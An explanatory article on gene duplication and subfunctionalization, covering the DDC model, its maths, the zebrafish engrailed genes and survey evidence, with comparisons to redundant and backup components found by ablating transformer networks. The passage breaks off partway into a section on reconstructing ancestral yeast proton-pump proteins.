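# Gene Duplication, Subfunctionalization and Redundant Circuits in Trained Networks

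## What redundancy means in genomes and in transformers

Gene duplication is a copying error that leaves a genome with two copies of a gene instead of one. At first, the organism can usually lose either copy without harm. Over many generations the copies diverge, and sometimes the organism ends up needing both, although neither does anything the original gene did not do. Geneticists call this outcome subfunctionalization.

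Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, also contain parts with overlapping functions. Switching off one component of a trained transformer often barely changes the output, because other components make up for the loss. Researchers have borrowed terms from genetics to describe this, including "knockout" and "degeneracy". How far the comparison holds depends on where the overlap came from and what happens when several parts fail at once.

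### Genes and their copies

A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for a product, usually a protein. Its coding region specifies the protein's sequence. Its regulatory elements, of which there can be many, are sites where other proteins bind to turn the gene on or off in a particular tissue or at a particular stage of development. *Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations* (Force, Lynch and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of the fruit fly gene *cut*, where a region of about 120,000 DNA letters controls the gene's activity in the excretory tubules, the nervous system, parts of the developing wing and leg, and other tissues. Mutations in that region fall into five classes, which affect these tissues differently.

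A subfunction is a part of a gene's job that mutation can destroy separately from the rest. Force and colleagues define it by a breeding test. Two defective versions of a gene complement each other if an organism that carries both is healthy because each version supplies what the other lacks. Their defects then belong to different subfunctions.

A null mutation destroys a function completely. In the coding region it disables the whole gene, while in a regulatory element it may remove a single subfunction. Every mutation starts in one individual, and its later frequency in the population depends on purifying selection and genetic drift. Purifying selection removes harmful variants because their carriers leave fewer offspring. Genetic drift is change in frequency by chance alone, and it determines the fate of variants that don't affect survival. A variant reaches fixation when every member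 of the population carries it.

Paralogs are two genes in one genome that descend from the duplication of a single gene. While they are still identical, a null mutation in one is nearly harmless, so drift can carry it to fixation. If null mutations occur in each copy at a rate *u* per generation, the chance that one copy has lost its function after *t* generations is roughly 1 − e^(−2*ut*), provided the population is not too large. With *u* at one in a million, the chance is about 86 percent after a million generations.

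The classical fates of a copy are three:

- **Nonfunctionalization:** one copy fixes a null mutation and decays into a pseudogene, a dead remnant of a gene.
- **Neofunctionalization:** one copy acquires a function that the ancestral gene did not have, and selection spreads it while the other copy keeps the old job.
- **Subfunctionalization:** the copies lose different subfunctions, after which the organism needs both to do the ancestral job. The duplication–degeneration–complementation (DDC) model derives this result from neutral losses alone.

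The idea that a spare gene copy allows new functions to evolve goes back to the geneticist Susumu Ohno, who argued that selection relaxes on one copy while the other stays under strong purifying selection. In their account of Ohno's theory in *The Phenotypic Plasticity of Duplicated Genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, Mattenberger, Sabater-Muñoz and colleagues (2016) point out that many of the changes the relaxed copy accumulates are harmful and lead to its loss.

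A fourth possibility is that the two copies continue to overlap in function. *Gene duplication and the evolution of moonlighting proteins* (Espinosa-Cantú, Ascencio and colleagues, 2015) describes the long persistence of seemingly dispensable copies as the "problem" of genetic redundancy. Theory makes this persistence hard to explain. *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes* (Krakauer and Nowak, 1999) reviews the models and finds that two identical genes with equal mutation rates cannot both last, because drift eventually silences one. If the rates differ, selection eliminates the copy that mutates faster.

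Some asymmetry has to preserve the pair. The less effective copy may also mutate less often. Or one gene may have its own function and also back up its partner's, in which case the overlap persists if mutation destroys the backup function less easily than the partner's main one. A spare can also be preserved because it helps within a single lifetime, like a duplicate flight system in an aircraft, if each gene mutates less often than its partner fails during development. Sometimes the organism benefits from having more of the gene product.

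Lasting overlap seems to be a minority outcome. *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* sorted yeast gene pairs from small-scale duplications and found that 42 could still back each other up and 186 could not. These counts also depend on what a laboratory can measure. Krakauer and Nowak call copies redundant when knocking out one has no measurable effect, and they cite a warning that such experiments are too coarse to prove that two genes do exactly the same thing.

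### Transformers and the removal of parts

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The training program feeds the network a batch of text and computes the loss, a measure of how poorly the network predicted each next token (a word or piece of a word). It then calculates which direction of small change in each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this with new text many thousands of times. Evolution acts on a population of competing variants, whereas gradient descent changes a single network step by step, mostly following the slope of the loss.

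A transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token of its input. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It scores how well each earlier token matches the current one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes the numbers at each token separately. At the end, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, two heads that add the same numbers at the same position have the same effect on all later computation.

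A circuit is a set of components that together produce a given behavior, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence. Researchers identify these components by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and seeing what changes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) loosely compares ablation to a genetic knockout. Ablation has three common forms.

- **Zero ablation** replaces the component's output with zeros.
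- **Mean ablation** replaces it with its average over many inputs.
- **Resampling ablation** replaces it with the value that the component takes on another input.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that ablating with averages lowers the risk of pushing the network into states that never occur in normal use. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn that changing the form of ablation can yield a different circuit for the same model and task.

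A component adds to the logits itself, which is its direct effect, and also changes what later components read and therefore what they add. Suppose a head contributes 2 points directly to the logit of the correct word, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.5. Later components must then have added 1.5 points more than before. Researchers call this offset self-repair. A backup head is one that does little in the intact model but much more after other heads are removed. The best-known examples come from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on a task where it completes a sentence with a name.

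### Measuring a joint loss

Removing one part at a time can mislead when another part covers for it. The joint-loss interaction addresses this by taking the damage from removing two parts together and subtracting the sum of the damage from removing each alone. If removing part A causes 1 unit of damage, removing part B causes 1 and removing both causes 10, the interaction is 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. The invented cases below show the range of interactions.

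| Relation between the parts | Cost of losing A | Cost of losing B | Cost of losing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated jobs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Each covers for the other | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Links in one chain | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

Positive interactions also occur in real networks. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) studied unusually influential rows of weights inside feed-forward layers. In DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences, they found a pair of rows whose joint effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects.

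Testing pairs can also miss redundancy. If any one of three parts can do the whole job, removing one or two has no effect, but removing all three stops the job from being done, which no pairwise test would have predicted. For this reason, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) extend the formula to sets of any size in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They also prove that, while the rest of the model is intact, a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component on the measurements they consider, which include its activity and the effect of removing it alone.

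Yeast geneticists usually work with fitness, often measured as growth relative to a normal strain, and they expect the effects of independent losses to multiply. They measure the interaction as ε = W₁₂ − W₁·W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the fitnesses of the two single mutants and W₁₂ is that of the double mutant. If each single mutant grows at 0.9 of the normal rate, the double mutant should grow at 0.81. If it actually grows at 0.3, then ε = −0.51. The sign is the opposite of the joint-loss interaction's, because fitness falls as damage rises. If damage is defined as the negative logarithm of fitness, products become sums and the additive formula applies. A language model's loss is already the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so adding losses is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

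### Copies, and unlike parts that do the same job

Redundancy can mean overlap in function between paralogs, which began as one gene, or between parts that have no common origin and may look nothing alike. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, use the term degeneracy for the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output, and argue that it occurs at every level of biology. In the genetic code, for example, several three-letter DNA words stand for the same amino acid. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, stresses that the overlap is partial, with parts that substitute for each other under some conditions and do different things under others. Two separate chemical pathways for breaking down glucose are an example.

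Duplication refers to how parts arose, so a pair can be both duplicated and degenerate in its present structure and function. Paralogs start out identical and become degenerate as they diverge; one of Whitacre's examples is a family of related yeast genes. Ordinary training starts each attention head from its own random numbers and includes no step that copies one head into another. Nobody has shown that backup heads arise by copying, so calling them paralogs would imply a shared origin for which there is no evidence.

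"Degeneracy" is a safer word than "redundancy" for what researchers have found in ordinary networks. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia language models, varying how common the input tokens were. The circuits differed in structure but transferred from one kind of input to another, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of the circuit's performance. Some of the variety came from the search method, because repeated runs on the same kind of input also returned different circuits. The result is therefore better evidence that one computation has many adequate descriptions than that the models contain many separate mechanisms.

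### Four tests and two claims

Geneticists themselves use the word subfunctionalization loosely. Espinosa-Cantú and colleagues distinguish the neutral process from another in which the ancestral gene had two jobs that interfered with each other, and selection then improved each copy at one of them. That second process ends in a similar division of labor, but it involves a gain. Subfunctionalization in the strict sense has to pass four tests:

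1. **Overlap:** the parts began with overlapping jobs.
2. **Loss:** each part has lost some of that job.
3. **No gain:** neither part acquired a new or better function along the way.
4. **Need:** the system now needs each of them.

The need test is done by removing parts of the present system. The other three tests require knowing the system's history. Geneticists reconstruct that history from related species that never duplicated the gene, and neural network researchers can read it from checkpoints saved during training. The need test is also the easiest to pass for the wrong reason, since two parts that never had anything in common can both be necessary.

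Ohno's claim, in general form, is that redundancy frees parts to take on new functions. Whitacre's simulations suggest that this depends on the kind of redundancy. Systems built from identical proteins withstood mutation well but could reach few new forms, while systems whose proteins overlapped only partly in function were both robust and able to change. These were abstract models supporting an opinion paper, and they don't establish what real genes do.

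The other claim is that redundancy produces hidden dependencies, which single removals do not reveal. One part depends on another if it stops working properly when the other is gone. For example, *The role of structural pleiotropy and regulatory evolution* cites experiments in which some yeast proteins became unstable when their paralog was missing. A single deletion reveals this kind of dependency if researchers also check the partner protein. Continued overlap in function is harder to detect. When subfunctionalization is complete, losing either copy does visible harm, but when two parts still cover for each other, each looks dispensable until both fail together.

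If the first claim holds for neural networks, further training could lead a model with redundant components to behaviors that a less redundant model would not reach, because one component can change while another still performs the original function. If the second claim holds, an auditor who removes components one at a time and sees no effect cannot conclude that those components are unimportant.

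## The duplication–degeneration–complementation model

The classical theory of gene duplication underestimates how many duplicate genes survive. At one null mutation per million gene copies per generation, the formula 1 − e^(−2*ut*) implies that most spare copies should disappear within a few million generations. Maize has one generation a year, and its genome doubled about 11 million years ago, when two closely related grasses hybridized. By this formula, fewer than one gene pair in a billion should have survived, but about 72 percent have.

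Force and colleagues collected similar figures from other species whose ancestors doubled their genomes. Several fish lineages have kept 30 to 75 percent of their duplicate genes for 50 to 100 million years, and the clawed frog *Xenopus laevis* has kept about half for 30 million years. These pairs don't seem to be slowly decaying. Both copies in the frog show signs of purifying selection, and null mutations are rare in living populations at genes that have kept both copies.

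Biologists had already proposed several explanations. The copies might have acquired new functions far more often than theory predicted, but Force and colleagues knew of no convincing evidence that most of them had. Selection might remove individuals that lack any working copy, but this protects a pair only in very large populations, and the frog data did not fit this explanation. The organism might need a double dose of the product, but Force and colleagues pointed out that for most of the enzyme genes in question, some related species with a doubled genome had lost a copy.

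The classical model treats a gene as having a single function, so a harmful mutation can only push a spare copy toward losing that function. In the duplication–degeneration–complementation model, if a gene has several subfunctions that can fail separately, harmful mutations can also make both copies indispensable.

### How losses preserve both copies

The model begins with two complete copies of a gene, produced by a genome doubling. The gene has *z* subfunctions, each with its own regulatory element. Null mutations occur in each element at rate u_r and in the coding region of each copy at rate u_c. A diploid organism has four alleles, two of each copy, and the model assumes that one working allele is enough for each subfunction. Beneficial mutations are rare enough to ignore. The population is small enough for drift to decide the fate of each mutation, so null mutations reach fixation at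 the same rate as they arise in a single gene. The outcome then depends only on *z* and the two mutation rates.

A first null mutation in either coding region kills that copy and ends the process. A first mutation in a regulatory element takes one subfunction away from one copy and leaves both copies alive. The probability of this second outcome is the share of regulatory mutations in the total:

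P(both copies survive the first hit) = z·u_r / (u_c + z·u_r)

Say that copy A has lost the element that turns the gene on in nerve cells. Copy B now has the only working version, so purifying selection removes any mutation that disables B's nerve element or its coding region. Drift can still fix mutations in A's coding region, in A's other z − 1 elements, and in the same z − 1 elements of B. Their total rate is u_c + 2(z − 1)·u_r. If the next mutation to reach fixation disables one of B's elements, for instance the one for muscle, then A is the only source of the gene product in muscle and B the only source in nerve cells. The organism can no longer lose either copy. The probability that this happens at the second hit is:

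P_S,2 = [z·u_r / (u_c + z·u_r)] × [(z − 1)·u_r / (u_c + 2(z − 1)·u_r)]

The second mutation may instead disable another element of A. Both copies are still alive, but A has less left to lose. It may lose several elements in a row before B loses one, and it dies if a mutation reaches its coding region or if it runs out of elements. For a pair that survives at the *i*-th hit, after i − 1 losses in one copy and one in the other, the general formula is:

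P_S,i = [z·u_r / (u_c + z·u_r)] × ∏ [(z − j − 1)·u_r / (u_c + 2(z − j − 1)·u_r)], with the product taken from j = 0 to j = i − 2

The total probability of subfunctionalization adds up all the routes, from two hits to *z* hits:

P_S = P_S,2 + P_S,3 + … + P_S,z

The probability of nonfunctionalization is 1 − P_S. Force and colleagues call the process up to this point phase I. In phase II, the copies still share some subfunctions, and further null mutations remove each of these from one copy or the other at random. Selection acts only against mutations that would remove the last working version of a subfunction. Neither phase requires a beneficial mutation.

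Subfunctionalization can also be quantitative, a case the formulas leave out. Mutations can weaken the same element in both copies until their combined output just meets the organism's needs. From then on, selection opposes further weakening of either copy.

### A gene with five subfunctions

Suppose a gene has z = 5 regulatory elements, each of which suffers null mutations 0.3 times as often as the coding region. With the coding-region rate u_c set to 1, the five elements of a copy have a combined rate of 1.5, so both copies survive the first hit with probability 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. The second hit causes a complementary loss with probability 1.2 / 3.4, or about 0.353, so the probability of subfunctionalization in two hits is about 0.212. The probability of each longer route includes another factor. The table also gives the results for a ratio of 0.1.

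| Loss that preserves the pair | New factor at u_r/u_c = 0.3 | Probability at 0.3 | Probability at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second hit | 1.2 / 3.4 | 0.212 | 0.074 |
| Third hit | 0.9 / 2.8 | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Fourth hit | 0.6 / 2.2 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Fifth hit | 0.3 / 1.6 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
| Total | | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Harmful mutations alone would therefore preserve about three pairs in ten in the first case and about one in eleven in the second. Most of this probability comes from the shortest sequence of mutations that preserves both copies, because each additional mutation could instead disable the damaged copy completely.

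These totals fall short of the half that survived in the frog and the 72 percent in maize. Force and colleagues calculated that preservation becomes more likely than loss when a gene's regulatory elements together mutate about four times as often as its coding region. They thought the large and complicated regulatory regions of animals and plants might often meet this condition. The number of subfunctions also limits the probability of preservation. With only two, it can never exceed one half, however rare coding mutations are, because the second mutation is at least as likely to remove the damaged copy's last element as to strike the intact copy.

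Later estimates from real genomes point to lower values. Stark, Liberles and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of a mechanistic Markov model for gene duplicates evolving under subfunctionalization*, rewrote the process as a Markov chain, a system that jumps between states at fixed rates. The states count the elements lost so far, with one end state for a preserved pair and another for a dead copy. The chain predicts how many duplicates survive to any given age, and the team fitted that prediction to the genomes of human, mouse, rat and dog. The best fit had a few regulatory regions per gene and a coding region that mutates five to ten times as often as a single regulatory region. With three regions and those rates, the formula above gives a preservation probability of only about 4 to 10 percent. Stark and colleagues took the good fit as evidence that subfunctionalization consistently explains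 the evolution of many duplicates. But a survival curve can't show whether the surviving pairs divided their work, and other processes can also slow the loss of duplicates.

### The time scale, and overlap that lasts

Force and colleagues assumed that each regulatory element suffers a null mutation about once in 10 million years. Among the pairs that subfunctionalize, the average time to preservation is about 4 million years or less for genes with more than five elements. The longest average, 12.5 million years, is for genes with two. A tenfold higher mutation rate would make these times ten times shorter. Either way, a pair's fate is settled early by evolutionary standards, which explains why the surviving pairs in old polyploids look stable.

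Preservation usually comes before all the subfunctions have been divided between the copies. In the example with five subfunctions and a ratio of 0.3, an average of 2.4 subfunctions have only one working version when the pair is preserved, and the copies still share the others. The chance that a shared subfunction is still shared after a further *t* years is e^(−2u_r·t). With the same mutation rate, half of the shared subfunctions are still shared after 3.5 million years and about 14 percent after 10 million. Deleting one copy during this period would remove some functions and leave others, and the remaining functions would show no sign that the deleted copy had ever contributed to them.

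Some of the overlap between the copies can last indefinitely. The formulas assume that each subfunction has its own stretch of DNA, but regulatory elements often overlap, and one may lie entirely within another. For example, a gene might have three neighboring binding sites, *a*, *b* and *c*, where subfunction 1 needs *a* and *b*, subfunction 2 needs only *b*, and subfunction 3 needs *b* and *c*. If copy A loses *a* and copy B loses *c*, only copy B can perform subfunction 1 and only copy A can perform subfunction 3. Both of these subfunctions need *b*, so selection protects *b* in both copies. Both copies therefore keep subfunction 2.

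The two copies are redundant for subfunction 2, although selection never favored a backup. Selection preserves the redundancy because the shared site also serves functions that only one copy still performs. If the elements overlap but use separate binding sites, this protection is weaker, because small mutations can still degrade the embedded element in one copy without harming its neighbors.

### The engrailed genes of the zebrafish

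The best-known example in Force and colleagues' paper concerns the *engrailed* genes, which are active in particular cells of the developing embryo. Mice and chickens have two, *En1* and *En2*. Researchers already knew of three in zebrafish, *eng1*, *eng2* and *eng3*, and the group added a fourth, *eng1b*. A family tree built from the gene sequences showed that *eng1* and *eng1b* both descend from the gene that became *En1* in land vertebrates, and that they separated after the fish and land vertebrate lineages split.

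The group then checked how the duplication had happened. In the zebrafish, *eng1* lies on the same chromosome as *dlx2*, and *eng1b* on the same chromosome as *dlx5*. Both *dlx* genes correspond to one human gene, *DLX2*, which is on the same chromosome as human *EN1*. The duplication had therefore copied a whole stretch of chromosome, probably along with the rest of the genome. This matters for the model because a small copying error might have left out some of the regulatory elements, in which case the copy would have lacked them from the start instead of losing them later.

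In zebrafish embryos 28.5 hours after fertilization, *eng1* was active in the buds that grow into the front fins, and *eng1b* was active in a specific set of neurons in the hindbrain and spinal cord. In mice and chickens, the single *En1* gene is active in both the developing front limb buds and the corresponding neurons. The simplest explanation is that the ancestral gene had both activities and each zebrafish copy lost one, rather than that the ancestral gene had only one and a copy later gained the other.

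Force and colleagues claimed only that the data were consistent with their model. They thought a definitive test would identify the regulatory elements behind the two activities in zebrafish, other fish that share the duplication, fish whose lineage branched off before it, and land vertebrates such as mice and chickens. Elements missing from the duplicated genes would show that the losses had occurred in the genes' own DNA, and the unduplicated fish would be a closer guide to the ancestor than a mouse. The evidence for overlap and loss is therefore good but indirect. The comparison also covered only two of the places where these genes are active, so it can't exclude a gain of activity elsewhere, and the expression data don't establish that the fish needs both copies.

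The maize genes *ZAG1* and *ZMM2* have divided their work less completely. *ZAG1* is very active in the developing carpels, the female parts of the flower, and only weakly active in the stamens, the male parts. *ZMM2* is highly active in the stamens and absent from young carpels, but its activity rises later in the development of the female flower. The corresponding single genes in thale cress and snapdragon work in both organs. A null mutation in *ZAG1* harms only early carpel development, which suggests that *ZMM2* partly compensates for the loss by taking over later.

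### Population size

The calculations above hold when drift rather than selection decides the fate of mutations. According to Force and colleagues, this requires that the population size times the gene's null mutation rate not exceed 0.01. At one null mutation per million gene copies per generation, the population limit is 10,000. Ward and Durrett (2004), in *Subfunctionalization*, estimated a rate of one in 100,000 by assuming a gene of 1,000 DNA letters and a mutation rate of one in 100 million per letter. This higher rate lowers the limit to 1,000.

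The probability that both duplicates are preserved depends on the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one. It is usually much smaller than the number of living individuals. Lynch and Force (2000) found in *The probability of duplicate gene preservation by subfunctionalization* that the probability of preservation is appreciable when the effective size is about 100,000 or less. They also found that mutations that only weaken a subfunction make preservation more likely.

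Ward and Durrett studied how population size affects the probability of subfunctionalization. For a gene with two subfunctions in a very small population, they obtained 2·(u_r / (2u_r + u_c))², the DDC formula with z = 2. This is 2/9, or about 22 percent, if all the rates are equal, but only 1.4 percent if a regulatory element mutates a tenth as often as the coding region. In their simulations, which used equal rates, the probability stayed near 2/9 for small populations and fell exponentially as the population grew.

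They matched their simulated populations to humans and fruit flies by comparing population size times mutation rate. At the population size corresponding to humans, their fitted curves give a probability of subfunctionalization between about 8 and 23 percent, depending on whether the copies lie on the same chromosome and whether the organism is diploid. At the size corresponding to fruit flies, the probability is far below 1 percent. If the model is right, subfunctionalization by neutral losses should be common in species with small effective populations and practically absent in species like the fruit fly.

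Subfunctionalization becomes less likely in large populations because dividing the work between two copies leaves a chromosome slightly more vulnerable to mutation. When both copies sit side by side on a chromosome and have divided the work, a null mutation in either coding region is fatal, whereas if one copy is dead and the other complete, only the complete copy's coding region is at risk. Regulatory mutations are equally dangerous in both cases, because each subfunction depends on a single working element. Chromosomes with a dead copy therefore produce slightly more surviving offspring, an advantage about equal to the coding mutation rate. In a small population, drift outweighs this advantage, but in a large one, selection acts on it consistently and the dead copy becomes fixed. Ward and Durrett found the same exponential decline in subfunctionalization for copies on different chromosomes,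 although the frequencies behave differently there.

In their results, the time scale also depends strongly on the assumed mutation rate. With two subfunctions and every mutation rate set to one in 100,000 per generation, a gene pair takes about 39,000 generations on average to reach one of the two outcomes, plus the time that mutations need to spread through the population.

### Dosage balance

Many proteins work only when bound to partners, and a cell needs the partners in the right proportions. A subunit without a partner exposes a water-repelling surface that sticks to other molecules and can cause harm. When a whole genome doubles, the genes for all the partners double together, so the proportions stay the same. Silencing one copy of one gene then upsets the balance, so selection opposes losses that the DDC model treats as neutral.

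Wilson and Liberles (2023), in *Dosage balance acts as a time-dependent selective barrier to subfunctionalization*, added this effect to Stark and colleagues' Markov chain. They modeled a protein made of two subunits and calculated how much unbound subunit a cell would contain in each of four tissues after every possible loss. Fitness fell as total exposed surface rose. After a simulated genome doubling, pairs subfunctionalized more slowly than in the neutral version, but more eventually did. Selection blocks nonfunctionalization more strongly than subfunctionalization because losing a whole copy disturbs the balance in all four tissues, while losing one regulatory element disturbs it in only one. More pairs therefore survive long enough to subfunctionalize.

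Duplication of a single gene had the reverse effect. The new copy upsets the balance at once because the gene's partner has not been duplicated, and losing the copy restores the proportions. In this version, subfunctionalization was faster at the start, but fewer pairs ended up with both copies. How a duplicate arose therefore affects its chance of being kept, separately from how many subfunctions it has. In the figures, the curves with and without dosage balance cross within 700 generations, but this time is not realistic, because Wilson and Liberles gave the gene a coding region of 50,000 letters, which makes its null mutation rate more than a hundred times the rate Ward and Durrett used.

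The two models also give different predictions for large populations. With dosage balance, a larger effective population lengthens the delay after a genome doubling but raises the final proportion of subfunctionalized pairs, because selection is more effective at keeping both copies. Ward and Durrett found that large populations prevent subfunctionalization. In Wilson and Liberles' chain, mutations spread through the population one at a time, which leaves out the competition between chromosomes that drives Ward and Durrett's result. Telling which effect is stronger would require a model that includes both.

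### How often copies divide their work

Cases like *engrailed* show that the pattern exists, but its frequency is harder to establish, partly because surveys count different things. *Distinguishing Among Evolutionary Models for the Maintenance of Gene Duplicates* warns against confusing an evolutionary outcome, such as a division of ancestral functions, with the mechanism that produced it. This warning applies to most large surveys, which record where the two copies are active today. *When is it subfunctionalization and when is it not?* (Birchler, 2024) adds that a difference in expression between two copies does not by itself imply subfunctionalization.

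*Hagfish genome elucidates vertebrate whole-genome duplication events and their evolutionary consequences* (2024) classifies duplicate pairs by the tissues where each copy is active. A pair is potentially redundant if both copies are active in the same tissues, potentially subfunctionalized if each copy is active in some tissue where the other is not, and specialized if one copy is active in only a subset of the other's tissues. The first two categories are only potential because the researchers had no matching tissue data from an unduplicated relative. Without such data, two copies that each gained a new tissue can't be distinguished from two copies that each lost one.

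In 2016, Xun Lan and Jonathan Pritchard published the strongest challenge to the DDC model as a general explanation. They analyzed gene activity in 46 human and 26 mouse tissues. Few of the gene pairs that arose by duplication during the evolution of placental mammals had divided the tissues between their two copies, and such divisions took a long time to evolve. Most mammalian duplicates lie next to each other on the chromosome and may share regulatory elements, which would make it hard for one copy to lose activity in a tissue independently. Most young pairs had instead reduced their activity until the two copies together matched the output of a single-copy gene.

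According to the University of Lausanne's *Coregulation of tandem duplicate genes slows evolution of subfunctionalization in mammals* (2017), this sharing of output evolves quickly after duplication in Lan and Pritchard's model, in competition with the mutations that destroy one copy. If the copies share the output unequally, the lineage can slowly lose the weaker one. If a chromosomal rearrangement later separates them, their activity patterns can diverge and both may survive for a long time. The shared output resembles the quantitative route that Force and colleagues described, since the organism needs both copies to make enough product. However, subfunctionalization in the sense of dividing up tissues comes late in this account and does not explain why both copies survive at first.

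Lan and Pritchard studied young duplicates that mostly arose one gene at a time, whereas the DDC calculations were meant for genome doublings. The frog *Xenopus laevis* offers a fairer test because its genome doubled and that of its close relative *Xenopus tropicalis* did not, so *X. tropicalis* can represent the ancestor. Among about 1,300 duplicate pairs compared across 11 tissues, 68 had significantly reduced activity in at least two tissues. In a third of those 68, the reductions affected different copies in different tissues. These pairs make up fewer than 2 percent of the total, whereas half of the frog's genes have survived in duplicate. The count is a minimum because it misses partial reductions, tissues outside the sample and differences between cells within one tissue.

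The last of these gaps may be important. *Cell Type Resolved Expression of Duplicate Genes Retained From Whole Genome Duplication* (2025), on Atlantic salmon, points out that ordinary tissue samples average over all the cell types they contain, so two copies could work in different cells of the same organ and still appear to overlap completely. Single-cell methods avoid this problem. *Single-cell analysis of a salmonid immune system* (2026) examined 175 duplicate pairs in the immune cells of brown trout, a species whose ancestors underwent a genome duplication. In 49 percent of the pairs, the copies had identical or nearly identical patterns. In 39 percent, one copy was inactive in some cell groups where the other was active. Only 3 percent had each copy active in some groups where the other was inactive.

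The 39 percent are hard to classify. If one copy keeps the whole ancestral pattern and the other only part of it, the organism could lose the narrower copy and keep all the ancestral activity. Such a pair has gone through the first stage of the DDC model but not the second. Spider duplicates show the same asymmetry. *Assessing the Impact of Whole Genome Duplication on Gene Expression and Regulation* (2025) compares them with the single genes of a harvestman, a related arachnid whose genome was not doubled. The more active copy tended to be expressed in all three developmental stages sampled, and the less active one in only one or two. These narrower copies may be disappearing, or they may survive for reasons that can't be seen in expression data.

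Other surveys give much higher figures. *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain* (2026) scores each gene as a marker or non-marker of each cell type in four vertebrates and compares the result with an inferred ancestral state. Subfunctionalization accounted for about 78 percent of the changes, neofunctionalization for 21 percent, and loss by all copies for less than 1 percent. These are shares of changes, not gene pairs, so they exclude pairs that never diverged. A loss in only one copy counts as subfunctionalization, even if the other copy has lost nothing. The ancestral state is also uncertain for the oldest pairs, because the genome doublings preceded the split between these vertebrates. An activity that one copy gained soon after a doubling would look ancestral in all four.

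The claim that subfunctionalization is the most common route to long-term preservation therefore has less support than its frequent repetition suggests. *Zebrafish* (2024), a review of duplicate genes in that species, makes the claim for plants, animals and other eukaryotes and cites Lynch and Force, whose argument is theoretical. The review also describes several pairs beyond *engrailed* in which each fish gene does part of the job of one mammalian gene. These pairs show that the process recurs, but biologists tend to publish clear examples, so the collection is weak evidence of how often it happens.

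In the largest recent study, *Unveiling the functional fate of duplicated genes through expression profiling*, Warwick Vesztrocy, Glover and colleagues (2025) used protein sequences to analyze the family trees of more than 15,000 gene families from 143 species. They estimated a typical rate of evolution for each family and used it to predict how much each copy should have changed since a duplication. In 86 percent of the duplications, the two copies had evolved at similar rates. In the other 14 percent, one copy had changed significantly faster or slower than the other.

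Ohno's theory, in which one copy keeps the original function while the other drifts, predicts unequal rates, but this result suggests that strongly unequal protein evolution is the exception. The result does not show that the equal pairs subfunctionalized, because two copies would also evolve at similar rates if they still had the same function or if the organism kept both for their combined output. Moreover, the DDC model mainly concerns regulatory elements, which can disappear without any change in the protein. Warwick Vesztrocy and colleagues also compared gene activity in 16 animal and 20 plant species. Copies that had evolved at unequal rates were less often active together, and the faster one tended to be active in fewer tissues.

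One gene family in their study shows how much the choice of measurement matters. The fruit fly needs a single gene, *mdlc*, for both neuronal development and sperm production. The corresponding gene duplicated independently in the ancestors of humans and of mice. In humans, one copy kept the broad activity and the role in neurons, while the other is active only in the testis and is essential for the cell divisions that produce sperm. In mice, one copy is necessary for neuronal development and the other for sperm production, the division of labor the DDC model predicts. Yet the two mouse proteins have evolved at similar rates and both genes are active in many tissues, so the pair would have looked redundant in a survey of sequences or expression alone.

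## The yeast proton pump and the mouse Hox1 genes

Surveys of living species show where two gene copies are active now, but what the single ancestral gene did has to be inferred. Two research groups tested such inferences by putting a version of the undivided gene into a living organism to see whether it could do the work that two genes now share. One group rebuilt proteins that fungi probably had hundreds of millions of years ago and put them into baker's yeast. The other gave mice a single gene with regulatory elements from two.

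### A ring that needs three proteins

The V-ATPase pumps protons (hydrogen ions) across membranes inside a cell into compartments such as the yeast vacuole, making them acidic. Part of the pump is a ring of proteins in the membrane that carries the protons across as it turns. In animals and most other organisms whose cells have a nucleus, the ring contains one copy of a protein called Vma16 and several copies of a related protein, Vma3. Fungi have a third protein, Vma11, which fills a single position in the ring. A fungus that lacks any of the three has no working pump.

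Vma3 and Vma11 are paralogs from a gene duplication that predates the last common ancestor of living fungi, which lived about 800 million years ago. Vma16 comes from a much older duplication in the same family. The need for a third protein could have arisen because Vma11 gained a new function or because Vma3 and Vma11 each lost part of the old one. Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues tested these possibilities in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012).

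They described a ring of six subunits, but later work found ten. *Structural and Functional Diversity of Two ATP-Driven Plant Proton Pumps* reports that the yeast ring has eight copies of Vma3 and one each of Vma11 and Vma16, while the mammalian ring has nine copies of one protein and one of another. The correction doesn't affect the experiments, which depend only on Vma11 and Vma16 each having one fixed position.

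### Rebuilding extinct proteins

Ancestral protein reconstruction estimates the sequence of an extinct protein from the sequences of its present-day descendants. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. Researchers line up the descendants' sequences, infer a family tree and fit a model of how often one amino acid replaces another. For each position in the ancestor, they then calculate the probability of every amino acid, given today's sequences, and choose the most probable. If valine has a probability of 70 percent and isoleucine 25 percent at some position, they use valine, and careful researchers also test a version with isoleucine.

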